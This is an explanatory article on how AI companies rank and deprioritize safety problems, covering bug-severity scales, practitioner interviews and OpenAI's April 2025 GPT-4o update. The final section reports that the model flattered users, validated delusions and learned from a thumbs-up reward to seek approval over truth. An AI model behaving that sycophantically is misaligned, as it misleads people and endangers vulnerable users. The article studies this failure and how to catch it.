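# How engineers inside AI companies triage and deprioritize safety issues

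## How a safety problem gets ranked, fixed or left

Triage means sorting problems by urgency when there are too many for people to handle. The word comes from the French *trier*, "to sort", and French medical services first used it for dividing patients into immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases. Software companies borrowed it for a similar problem. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers, puts the number of bug reports received by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, at around 300 a day.

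AI companies have to rank the faults in their models because testing before a release turns up more than anyone can repair in time, and users find more afterwards. Many of these faults are quality problems, such as a wrong date or a clumsy tone. Others are safety problems, such as dangerous medical advice or help with building a weapon. Whoever ranks them also decides, in effect, which ones users will encounter. A safety fix can be any change that reduces a known risk, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, writing a new test, or delaying or withdrawing the product. Deprioritizing a problem means leaving it below other work, either by explicit decision or because nobody got round to it.

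Most of the public evidence about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, concerns OpenAI. OpenAI has published more than its competitors, and more has leaked from it, but that doesn't show how well any of these companies handles safety problems.

### From a report to a release decision

Engineers may find a problem when a tester provokes a bad answer, or when an evaluation (a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies) gives a worse score than it did last month. After release, they may learn of one from a user complaint or an alert from monitoring software. One fault in a large system can set off a cascade of alerts, as Zhao and colleagues describe, so the on-call responder (the employee on duty to judge and act on alerts) first has to work out how many problems there are.

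Complaints from people tend to include too little detail. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told them that a repair also depends on the version, the access channel and the user's location. A complaint about "Claude" might concern any of several models and modes, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. The forms in the survey have between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms would help the people who receive reports but would discourage filing.

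Somebody then merges the duplicates, rates what remains and finds an owner. Job titles and the exact division of work vary, but typically an engineer reproduces the fault and estimates how much work the repair will take. A product manager, who is responsible for what the product does and when it ships, weighs that work against new features and other complaints. A safety team, if the company has one, tests for harm and makes the case for how serious the problem is. If they disagree, they can escalate the problem to someone with more authority or a wider view. At the top, an executive can hold the launch or accept the risk.

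Under Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla*, engineering managers name a triage owner for each component of the browser, and engineering and release managers review any serious bugs still open at the end of a cycle. Feature requests normally go to product managers, get no severity rating, and drop out of later triage searches. This rule is harmless for a browser, but an AI company that copied it would have to be careful, because a missing safety filter is easy to file as a feature request.

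Even in ordinary software, deciding who should fix a bug is hard, and teams pass misdirected reports back and forth so often that researchers have a name for it, "bug tossing". A harmful answer from a model has more possible owners than most bugs. The fix could fall to the people who trained the model, the people who wrote its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), or the people who run the filters, and each group can plausibly think it is another group's job.

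The next step is the release decision. A launch-blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops a release until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts the risk. A tracking evaluation produces a number that people record and discuss, but a bad number does not by itself stop the release. Ordinary software projects make a similar distinction. *GitHub Issue Priorities*, the rules for the open-source data-processing project Apache Beam, says that most bugs of the second-highest priority should block a release. AI companies make the distinction too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes some tests as blocking and others as a way to follow progress.

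When a blocking test fails, whoever wants to launch has to justify it, but when a tracking test looks bad, whoever wants to wait has to justify the delay, perhaps after the company has already announced a launch date. So a good part of the ranking happens long before anyone finds the problem, when somebody decides which tests block a launch and at what score.

The problem then has one of four outcomes. Engineers may fix it by removing the cause, or patch it by suppressing the symptom and leaving the cause in place. Someone with the authority to do so may accept it as a risk, or people may forget it. Outsiders, and sometimes people inside the company, have trouble telling the last two apart because both may leave only an open entry in the backlog, the list of known problems and tasks waiting to be worked on.

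### How software teams rank bugs

Most teams label each bug with a severity, which is how bad it is, and a priority, which is when someone should work on it. Severity helps determine priority. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) recommends that every bug have a severity rating before it leaves triage, because a bug without one can end up in the wrong place in the queue.

The documentation for Google's Issue Tracker, a database of bugs and tasks, sets out a common priority scale that combines the share of users affected, the function lost and whether there is a workaround. P0 is a full outage, or the loss of a critical function for everyone with no known workaround. It calls for as many people as are needed to fix it. P1 significantly affects a large percentage of users. P2, the default, includes problems that would rank higher if they had no reasonable workaround. P3 can wait until someone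 is free, and P4 is for things like how pleasant the interface is to use.

A frequent bug can also rank as high as a more harmful one. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* gives the second-highest rating, S2, to a bug that could drive a user to another browser, whether because of the harm it does or because it occurs often. One of Mozilla's examples is an important message that users of the dark theme cannot see. It did not get the top rating because it occurred on only one operating system and left the browser's functions intact.

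The work a fix requires also affects how a problem is ranked. *Wayback Machine* (2020), a study that replays the history of open-source bug databases, notes that triagers may weigh whether a report is valid and reproducible, how severe it is, and even pressure from customers. It compares several rules for choosing the next bug, including most severe first, least effort first, and a mixture that gives priority and effort equal weight. Starting with the bugs that take the least effort helps a team shorten its list, but it delays work on dangerous problems if they are also laborious to fix.

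These labels are judgments, not measurements. Two sensible people can rate the same bug differently, and someone who wants to ship has a reason to rate it lower. *ADPTriage* (2022), which models how bugs are assigned to developers, leaves out severity and priority because researchers usually consider them subjective. However, earlier studies it cites found that developers fix higher-rated bugs sooner.

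### Why model behavior fits these scales badly

Engineers can usually reproduce a conventional bug by following a set of steps, but a language model may answer the same question well a thousand times and badly once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difference in scale between evaluations, which typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployment, where models process billions a day. If each query has probability *p* of producing the bad behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, even when *p* is tiny.

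Their remedy is to ask each test question many times, estimate how likely it is to draw the bad answer, and extrapolate from the riskiest questions to a much larger set. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. This is a real improvement on having no estimate, but it is still coarse for triage, because a factor of ten often separates the top of a list from the middle.

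There is also usually no faulty line of code to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in unusual detail. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in some answers asked the team to include it. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The word was not common enough to look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not investigate further until GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise. The team then found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". A training reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the setting.

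OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so OpenAI patched that model by adding an instruction to its prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool, to suppress the goblins. Adding a sentence to a prompt is quick, but a change to training has to wait for the next training run. *Beyond Learning* (2026) observes that recovering an ability lost in an update usually takes additional training, task-specific data or changes to the model's architecture. Engineers interviewed for *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described when their teams retrained models. One team retrained its recommendation model weekly, while another waited until it had collected 50 good examples of forged documents.

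Patches and skipped tests add to technical debt, the future work that a shortcut creates. *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems* (Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber, 2025) studied four Swedish AI firms. Staff at one of them said that saving resources in the short run usually led to inadequate testing or documentation, which made later maintenance much harder. A prompt patch creates similar debt, because someone has to remember why the instruction is there and check whether the next model still needs it.

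A repair can also break something that worked. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models on questions the older model had answered correctly. For each pair, these included 43 to 125 problems from a standard programming benchmark, and the newer model failed 10 to 17 of them. No single warning sign predicted, across all tasks and updates, which answers would break. The models were small and the updates were general upgrades rather than safety repairs, so these numbers do not apply to safety repairs on large models. But after changing a model, engineers probably still have to retest far more than the behavior they meant to change.

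Microsoft's guide for AI systems grades security flaws from Critical to Low, but it doesn't grade harmful content. An attack that steals another user's data without a single click from the victim counts as Critical. For harmful content, Microsoft weighs the context and decides whether it is in scope for investigation, "without severity ratings", so abusive language and new information about chemical weapons can end up under the same heading.

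OpenAI runs a program that pays outsiders for safety reports (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an attack that hijacks an AI agent through planted text must work at least 50% of the time. Flaws outside the program's listed categories may qualify if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These conditions keep out low-quality reports, but a rare harmful answer with no known cause would meet neither. The conditions govern payments to outsiders, not OpenAI's internal ranking.

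### One hypothetical problem, ranked three ways

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and in 1 of every 50,000 it tells someone with heart attack symptoms to rest and wait. That makes 2,000 such answers a day. An evaluation of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 2% chance of catching at least one. For a 95% chance, the team would need roughly 150,000 conversations, and about as many more to show that a fix had worked. Testers who already suspect the problem can find it with far fewer by asking about chest pain directly.

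It is in a queue with two other invented problems. One is a formatting fault that garbles 1 in 200 conversations. The other is in a small invoicing feature with 20,000 conversations a day, where 1 in 100 ends with a wrong total.

| Hypothetical problem | Rate | Cases per day | Worst outcome | Rank by rate | Rank by daily count | Rank by worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack advice | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | Death | 3 | 2 | 1 |
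| Garbled formatting | 1 in 200 | 500,000 | Annoyance | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong invoice totals | 1 in 100 | 200 | Lost money | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The medical problem comes last, second or first, depending on the ranking method, even when everyone has the facts right. It would probably not reach P1 on Google's scale, because 0.002% of conversations is far from a large percentage of users. Mozilla's scale would rank it higher, because harm alone is enough for S2.

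The rate also depends on what the team divides by. If 1 million of the day's conversations are about medical symptoms, the same 2,000 answers amount to 1 in 500 of those. The invoicing fault's rate falls to 1 in 500,000 if the team divides by all the chatbot's traffic.

An average also hides how the risk is spread across queries, which Jones and colleagues capture with three separate measures. Aggregate risk is the chance that the behavior appears at least once across a given number of queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries that produce it with more than a chosen probability, and worst-query risk is the probability for the single most dangerous query. Our 1 in 50,000 could mean that every conversation has the same tiny chance of going wrong, or that one rare way of describing chest pain produces the bad answer almost every time. The daily count is the same in both cases, but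 in the second, engineers can target that phrasing with a filter, and anyone who uses it is in serious danger.

If the filter wrongly blocked 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, it would interrupt 10,000 people a day to prevent at most 2,000 bad answers. That is surely worth it if the bad answers concern heart attacks, but not if they are only mildly rude.

### Why some problems stay unfixed

No team fixes everything on its list. In the triage guidance shipped with Firefox 143, Mozilla refers to "already sizable backlogs" and asks triagers to at least keep them from getting worse. Mozilla's *Priority Definitions* include a level for bugs that Mozilla will not fix itself, though it will accept a fix from a volunteer. Mozilla also assumes in its triage rules that a minor bug in the backlog that has shipped in one version of Firefox will ship in the next. Google's tracker has several ways to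 close an entry without a fix, including one for changes that are not reasonably possible.

Leaving a problem unfixed can also be the right decision. An engineer who spends a month fixing garbled formatting can't spend that month on the heart attack problem. Some fixes, like the overeager filter, do more harm than the original problem. Delaying a release also delays the fixes in it, and a company that refused to ship with any known fault would never ship, leaving its users with the faults in the old version.

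But scarcity only partly justifies leaving a safety problem unfixed. Executives decide how many people work on safety and when to launch, so "there was no time" often describes the result of an earlier decision. Scarcity also doesn't determine which problems should go unfixed. That choice can be judged by who made it, what score they used, whether they considered the worst outcome, and whether anyone had to review it later.

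That last condition is easy to neglect. Leaving the goblins alone was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in November 2025, but in its account OpenAI mentions no level at which someone would reopen the question, and it took about four months to retire the Nerdy personality. The delay did little harm with goblins, but in the same period the hypothetical chatbot, at 2,000 answers a day, would have given its advice about heart attacks about 240,000 times.

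## What interviews and surveys of practitioners report

Outsiders rarely see an AI company's backlog, so researchers usually study how its staff rank problems by asking them. Much of this research concerns responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related issues. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give RAI work lower priority than the rest of AI development.

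The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in several fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept a study only if its researchers had questioned or observed people who work on AI in industry, which ruled out papers that merely present a new tool. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. They used surveys in 28 and workshops in 26, and some combined these methods. Only three studies used contextual inquiry (watching people at work and asking questions along the way), and only two used controlled experiments. The literature therefore relies mostly on people's accounts of their own jobs, and they may misremember or hold things back.

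The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention the complaint, not the number of companies or problems. Researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. The figure doesn't show how many safety fixes a typical company drops, or which ones.

### More testing, but little more time for repairs

The review describes improvement over time. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and a few believed their work raised no such issues. Those who found a bias often did so by accident or heard about it from outside the company. Since 2023, many practitioners have described in-house procedures for fairness testing, and companies have created jobs such as RAI engineer and AI ethics specialist. In some companies, documenting a model's test results well now counts toward an employee's performance targets.

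Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, so some of the change could come from differences in who agreed to talk. One researcher, Vaast, avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

Deng and colleagues found repeated accounts of severely understaffed responsible AI (RAI) teams, and of managers assigning engineers to core model development first. RAI staff often have to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that product teams have already set, so they run superficial checks and skip deeper analysis. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups fare worse than large technology companies. Their staff recognize that testing for bias matters, but they are trying to keep the company alive and rarely have a team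 dedicated to bias testing.

These two trends can coexist because a company that hires a fairness specialist gains someone who finds problems but doesn't necessarily gain engineering time to fix them. If testing grows faster than repair, the backlog gets longer and triage matters more.

### What moves a problem up the list

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, studied how a company's structure affects responsible AI work. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations, in jobs ranging from engineering and product management to law. Of the 26, 21 were in the United States. More than half worked on their responsible AI projects alone. Eleven did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

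Most practitioners described companies that acted only when someone outside forced them to, typically after terrible press coverage. Some learned to use this by bringing up in meetings what might happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already headed for release.

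The interviewees also had trouble showing what their work achieved. Product teams track clicks, new users and the rate at which customers leave, none of which measure averted harm. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics. A team that has to justify safety fixes by gains in clicks will tend to choose the fixes that produce them.

Four years later, outside pressure was still the main reason practitioners gave for companies acting on responsible AI concerns. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023, choosing people who could see or influence how their companies set responsible AI priorities. The researchers asked what had made companies take a concern seriously enough to spend money on it. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press,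 and nearly all mentioned the law. The other factors were the company's type and funding, its commercial success, its culture and individual staff, and how easy the work was.

Several interviewees kept lists of other companies' public failures to show to their own managers. One pointed out that press attention makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak suit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. But fear of public criticism can discourage responsible AI work. At one company, staff avoided any visible measures because a journalist might find them inadequate. Another interviewee described executives who did not want to set a precedent that people would later hold them to.

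Ten of the 16 practitioners said that responsible AI (RAI) came second to a useful product and financial success. Few described anyone as opposed to it, but it lost priority because other work always seemed more urgent, and hiring freezes made this worse by adding to everyone's workload. Practitioners responded by making their requests small. One added a fairness change to a hardware migration that was happening anyway, and another cut down an internal review and presented it as quick and easy. A third said their team tried to guide projects rather than block them.

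That is sensible advice for someone with little power, but it distorts the ranking by favoring fixes that take little effort, much like the least-effort rule for ordinary bugs. Press coverage is also a flawed guide to severity, because some harms produce no complaints. A data scientist in another study noted that people with speech disabilities may be unable to use a voice product and so unable to report that it doesn't work for them.

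Practitioners can use the law and product quality to get around some of this. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people, most of them full-time employees, who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. One participant recalled a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but "had no actual responsibility for any product." Its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on. At several companies, the product teams that accepted ethics workers were often those whose members happened to care about fairness and had time to spare.

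Product teams were more likely to make a change if the ethics staff could present the problem as a compliance risk or a defect. The title refers to the problems this strategy leaves out. An ethics team can usually argue for fixing a model that gives wrong answers to some groups of users. It has a much harder time arguing that the company shouldn't offer a feature that works as designed and breaks no law.

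### Product managers and the reward for shipping

Engineers and ethics specialists tend to see the product manager as the person who decides. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked product managers whether that was true. They interviewed 25 product managers, all in the United States and mostly at technology companies, then surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Google funded the research.

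The interviewees mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. At large companies, some assumed that a specialist team had already checked for ethical problems. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. If engineers leave the decision to product managers, and product managers leave it to executives or a review team, a problem can be passed along without anyone deciding how important it is.

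An interviewee whom the researchers call Jae described the conflict over pay and status most directly: "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff." Jae worried about releasing AI features that nobody could audit, but people couldn't get promoted without shipping. This is one person's account, and the survey did not measure how companies award promotions. Other interviewees described a similar conflict between quick, measurable results and harms that might appear later.

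The mechanism can affect even careful managers. A two-week delay for more testing means a missed date and perhaps a worse performance review for the manager. If the testing prevents an injury six months later, nobody will know that it did. The delay is certain to hurt the manager, while its benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to strangers, so the manager may sincerely come to see a borderline problem as minor.

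In the survey, though, incentives were not the most common complaint. Respondents could choose as many challenges as they liked:

| Challenge in using generative AI responsibly | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unclear what "responsibility" looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |
| Lack of support | 17% |
| Unclear expectations or relevance to the respondent's role | 17% |

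The percentages need some caution. Because 27% of respondents ticked "none", at least a dozen people must have reported both a lack of clarity and no challenges. Only about half of the respondents were product managers by title, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. A fifth were in information technology, while others worked in manufacturing, retail or finance. People qualified if they used generative AI at work, even if they did not build it into anything, so the survey covers office use of chatbots as well as decisions about AI products.

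About 80% had taken at least one responsible AI measure, but they favored measures that took few resources. About 47% had considered and protected data privacy, while 30% had tested for bias and only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Smith and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with other factors, and controlled for industry and company size. Leadership commitment, written principles and a company policy on generative AI were each associated with higher odds of all eight measures in the survey. For leadership commitment, the odds were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high. Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with six measures, including bias testing, audits and adversarial testing, but not with privacy protection or transparency. A plausible explanation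 is that conscientious employees can take measures that require little effort on their own but need the company's backing for work that requires a team.

The largest odds ratio was for adversarial testing, which people at companies with a policy had 14.44 times the odds of doing. The difference in probability is smaller. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, 14.44 times the odds would mean about 43% at companies with one, which is less than nine times as high. The regression also does not show that writing a policy causes the testing. Smith and colleagues suggest that a company that takes the matter seriously may introduce both as parts of one plan.

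### When a problem belongs on two lists

The closest study of triage itself is *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 25 people at one large technology company, including data scientists, safety analysts, product managers and designers, about how its AI products affect disabled users. They do not name the company, but they worked there, and five of the six list Google as their affiliation.

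The company had two sets of rules for launches. Its accessibility rules were detailed and dealt mainly with conventional websites and apps, and each product team checked its own work against them. Its responsible AI (RAI) rules were broader and changed often, and a central team usually reviewed products against them. Formally, a product that failed either set could launch only with an exemption from senior leaders.

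Missing captions clearly came under the accessibility rules. When an image generator was asked for a disabled person and produced an angry old man in a wheelchair, the problem seemed to belong to the RAI reviewers. But their tests focused on race and gender and only sometimes also covered age or religion, and several participants said disability got little attention. Staff generally had no process for deciding where an ambiguous problem belonged.

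They also had no firm rule for which of these problems should stop a launch. A safety analyst said her team raised accessibility problems when they were "particularly salient", which in practice meant asking herself, "does this look extra bad to me?" For some launches, her team had not asked whether the product worked with a screen reader, which reads a display aloud to blind users. So even at a company with a formal launch gate, an individual reviewer can decide case by case which problems reach it.

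Even when everyone agreed that there was a problem, it was sometimes unclear who should fix it. A design manager on a software team recalled the hardware team asking who would fix an accessibility fault. Her colleagues replied that it belonged to the platform or the hardware, and the problem went round "like a hot potato". Software engineers would call this bug tossing. Another participant's team had built an application on a second team's model and delivered it to outside customers, and it was unclear whether the application team, the model team or the customers should deal with biased output.

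Experts who might have settled such questions often became unavailable. One team found a specialist who could help, then lost the contact because of a reorganization and layoffs. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered a central accessibility team that held office hours, but had more recently found only templates and self-service tools.

Some problems went unaddressed without anyone deciding to set them aside. A researcher wanted to study employees who used assistive technology, but the approval process, meant partly to protect such participants, took so long that the team had moved on by the time it ended. A data scientist working with speech recordings excluded those nobody could understand. A coworker thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities, but the team could not confirm this and had no plan for handling such recordings.

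A single severity score would not have been enough to settle one conflict between safety and accessibility. A team wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, and the RAI policy called for a filter that blocked sexual content. A safety analyst objected that sighted users could already see the same images, so the filter would deny blind users access to something everyone else had. Because the filter fixed a problem under the safety rules but created one under the accessibility rules, resolving the conflict takes someone with authority over both.

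Persistence sometimes worked. One manager noticed that her new AI team had no accessibility expert, added the company's minimum accessibility requirements to the product plan, and spent six months reminding colleagues about them. The team eventually funded the role, in her view because people "were just tired of me banging on about accessibility". This success depended on her willingness to take on extra work and annoy her colleagues.

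Moharana and colleagues usually spoke to only one person from each team, so they could not check most of these accounts against a colleague's. One participant said she had signed up to make clear that the company needed to do better, and satisfied people may have had less reason to volunteer. The study is good evidence of how problems get lost, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

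### Incentives, knowledge or ownership

Researchers offer three main explanations for this, and each calls for a different remedy. In the case of the hypothetical chatbot that tells a few people with heart attack symptoms to rest and wait, a product manager may know about the problem but will lose a promotion if the launch slips. The company could then change what it rewards. Or nobody may know, because the team has no test for medical advice and wouldn't know how to write one, in which case the company could train staff and build tests. Or the people who trained the model and the people who built the chatbot may each think the other group is handling it. The company could then name someone who has to resolve the problem and can hold the launch until it is done.

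Counting papers does not settle which explanation is right. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 studies that report a lack of expertise or training, and also more than 120 that report low priority. Because there are 161 studies in total, at least 81 must report both. More than 100 of the 161 also find that the available tools and guidelines are too general for the work at hand.

There is good evidence that practitioners' lack of knowledge is itself harmful. Some practitioners in the reviewed studies tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. Financial incentives would not have corrected these mistakes. Generative models have widened this knowledge gap because they can produce an enormous range of answers, and it is often unclear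 which groups a bad answer affects.

Practitioners also leave some problems alone after finding them. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, a research engineer noticed that an early model overrepresented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy in its depictions of disabled people. He traced this to specific training data but never tried to change it, because doing so would have been complicated. In another case at the company, people were surprised to find that a voice product lacked the captions required by the accessibility rules. The manager who described the resulting panic blamed the fact that it was nobody's job to check.

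The ethics specialists Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed provide a useful test of the ownership explanation. They had expertise, and most worked on ethics full-time, so in one sense the problems had owners. They still struggled to change products because other people had the authority and directed the engineers. Naming an owner probably helps only if that person also has the power to act. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups went further and wanted individual employees, internal committees, investors and board members to be able to veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule them for other reasons.

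Startups test for bias less than large firms do, even though their founders often know they should. In a company of ten people, it should be fairly easy to find out who is responsible for a model, whereas responsibility is more scattered in large firms. A lack of time and money is therefore the more likely cause, although small firms also have fewer specialists.

Privacy came first in all four of the reviewed studies that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns, while fairness and transparency ranked high in some and low in others. European law had also threatened companies with large fines over privacy for years. That suggests outside incentives can lead a company to assign the owners and create the training and tests that are missing according to the other two explanations. Deng and colleagues note that even the expectation of regulation has prompted some companies to write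 policies and assign staff. But privacy may be easier to define than fairness, so the comparison isn't decisive.

The product manager survey seems to suggest the opposite, since twice as many people complained about unclear responsibility as about incentives. But "unclear what responsibility looks like" could mean that the respondent lacks knowledge, or that executives have never said what they want. Only 17% found their own role unclear, which is some evidence against the ownership explanation, but a manager who wrongly assumes that another team has checked a product will not find their own role unclear.

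The studies suggest that companies fail to find or measure problems largely because they lack knowledge and tools. Known problems stay unfixed more because of incentives and authority than because of missing knowledge or tools. If so, a company that responds to a long backlog by buying better tests will mostly make the backlog longer. This explanation is inferred from testimony, and the two controlled experiments in the review are not enough to establish it.

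### Who is missing from the studies

Most participants are from Western countries. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Only nine studies had participants from Asia. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) partly fills this gap with 26 interviews covering 23 countries. Its participants also described fairness getting lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features, and many were unsure how to define or measure it. The pattern is evidently not confined to American technology companies, but with roughly one person per country, the study can't show how it varies between countries.

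Much of the research is about fairness, and most of it covers older kinds of AI that predict or classify, such as systems for scoring loan applications. Some of its lessons will not apply to other safety problems. To test whether a model treats two groups equally, a team usually needs to know who belongs to each, and privacy or discrimination law may stop it from collecting that information. A team testing whether a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon does not need that information. But it may have a harder time persuading executives if the best available argument is a list of other companies' scandals and the harm it is testing for has never happened.

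Deadlines and disputes over ownership seem more likely to carry over to frontier labs, but few researchers have been able to check because outsiders have trouble getting access to the people who do the work. Deng and colleagues recommend that future studies examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed and stakes of their work may produce different problems. Frontier labs have far more money than the startups in these studies, employ many more safety specialists, and are racing one another to release models.

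## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking someone's approval at the expense of telling them the truth or helping them. The new version praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, reports that when a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

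The decision to release this update is better documented than most release decisions at frontier labs. OpenAI published a postmortem on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. According to both accounts, staff noticed something wrong before the launch, and OpenAI launched anyway because users in a trial liked the model. The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem.

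### From many candidates to HH

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, after a shortened round of safety testing, and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones, and evaluate the result. For the April update, they built many versions with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve the model's science, coding and intuition.

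OpenAI narrowed the versions down to a handful that scored highest on offline evaluations of intelligence and safety, which use a prepared set of prompts instead of live users. It then ran an A/B test, giving the remaining versions to different users and comparing how those users responded. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

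That second result mattered to the product team. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI hired an outside firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why it would matter. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to the model to see how it behaved. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

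### Which tests could stop the launch

OpenAI's postmortem lists the checks that a new model went through at the time. The table combines that list with what the two accounts report about HH.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the launch decision | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Blocking | Among the best candidates |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly tracking | Not published |
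| Other offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Estimate of usefulness | Generally good |
| Vibe check | How the model felt to experienced staff | Judgment | Slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Evidence of what users liked | Positive |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Did not exist | None | None |

OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people try to break those models' safeguards.

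Tests built around malicious users will usually miss sycophancy, because they check whether someone can get forbidden material, such as instructions for a weapon. A user who has stopped taking medication and wants encouragement isn't attacking the model or asking for anything forbidden, and each reply may look harmless by itself. That user is the person at risk, but may be very happy with the conversation.

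OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should act, already prohibited sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. A researcher had described the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

### How the thumbs-up signal rewarded flattery

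After a model learns from large amounts of text, engineers refine it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers choose the signals and how much weight each gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

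An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Someone describes a bad business idea, and the model can answer candidly or flatter them. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.1*w*. The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.2, engineers could separately test two changes that each add 0.15 and find nothing wrong with either. Together the changes raise *w* to 0.5, and the model learns to flatter.

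In its postmortem, OpenAI gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also suspected changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the system message used at launch had also had unintended effects. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was probably the main cause, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates its effect from those of the other suspected causes.

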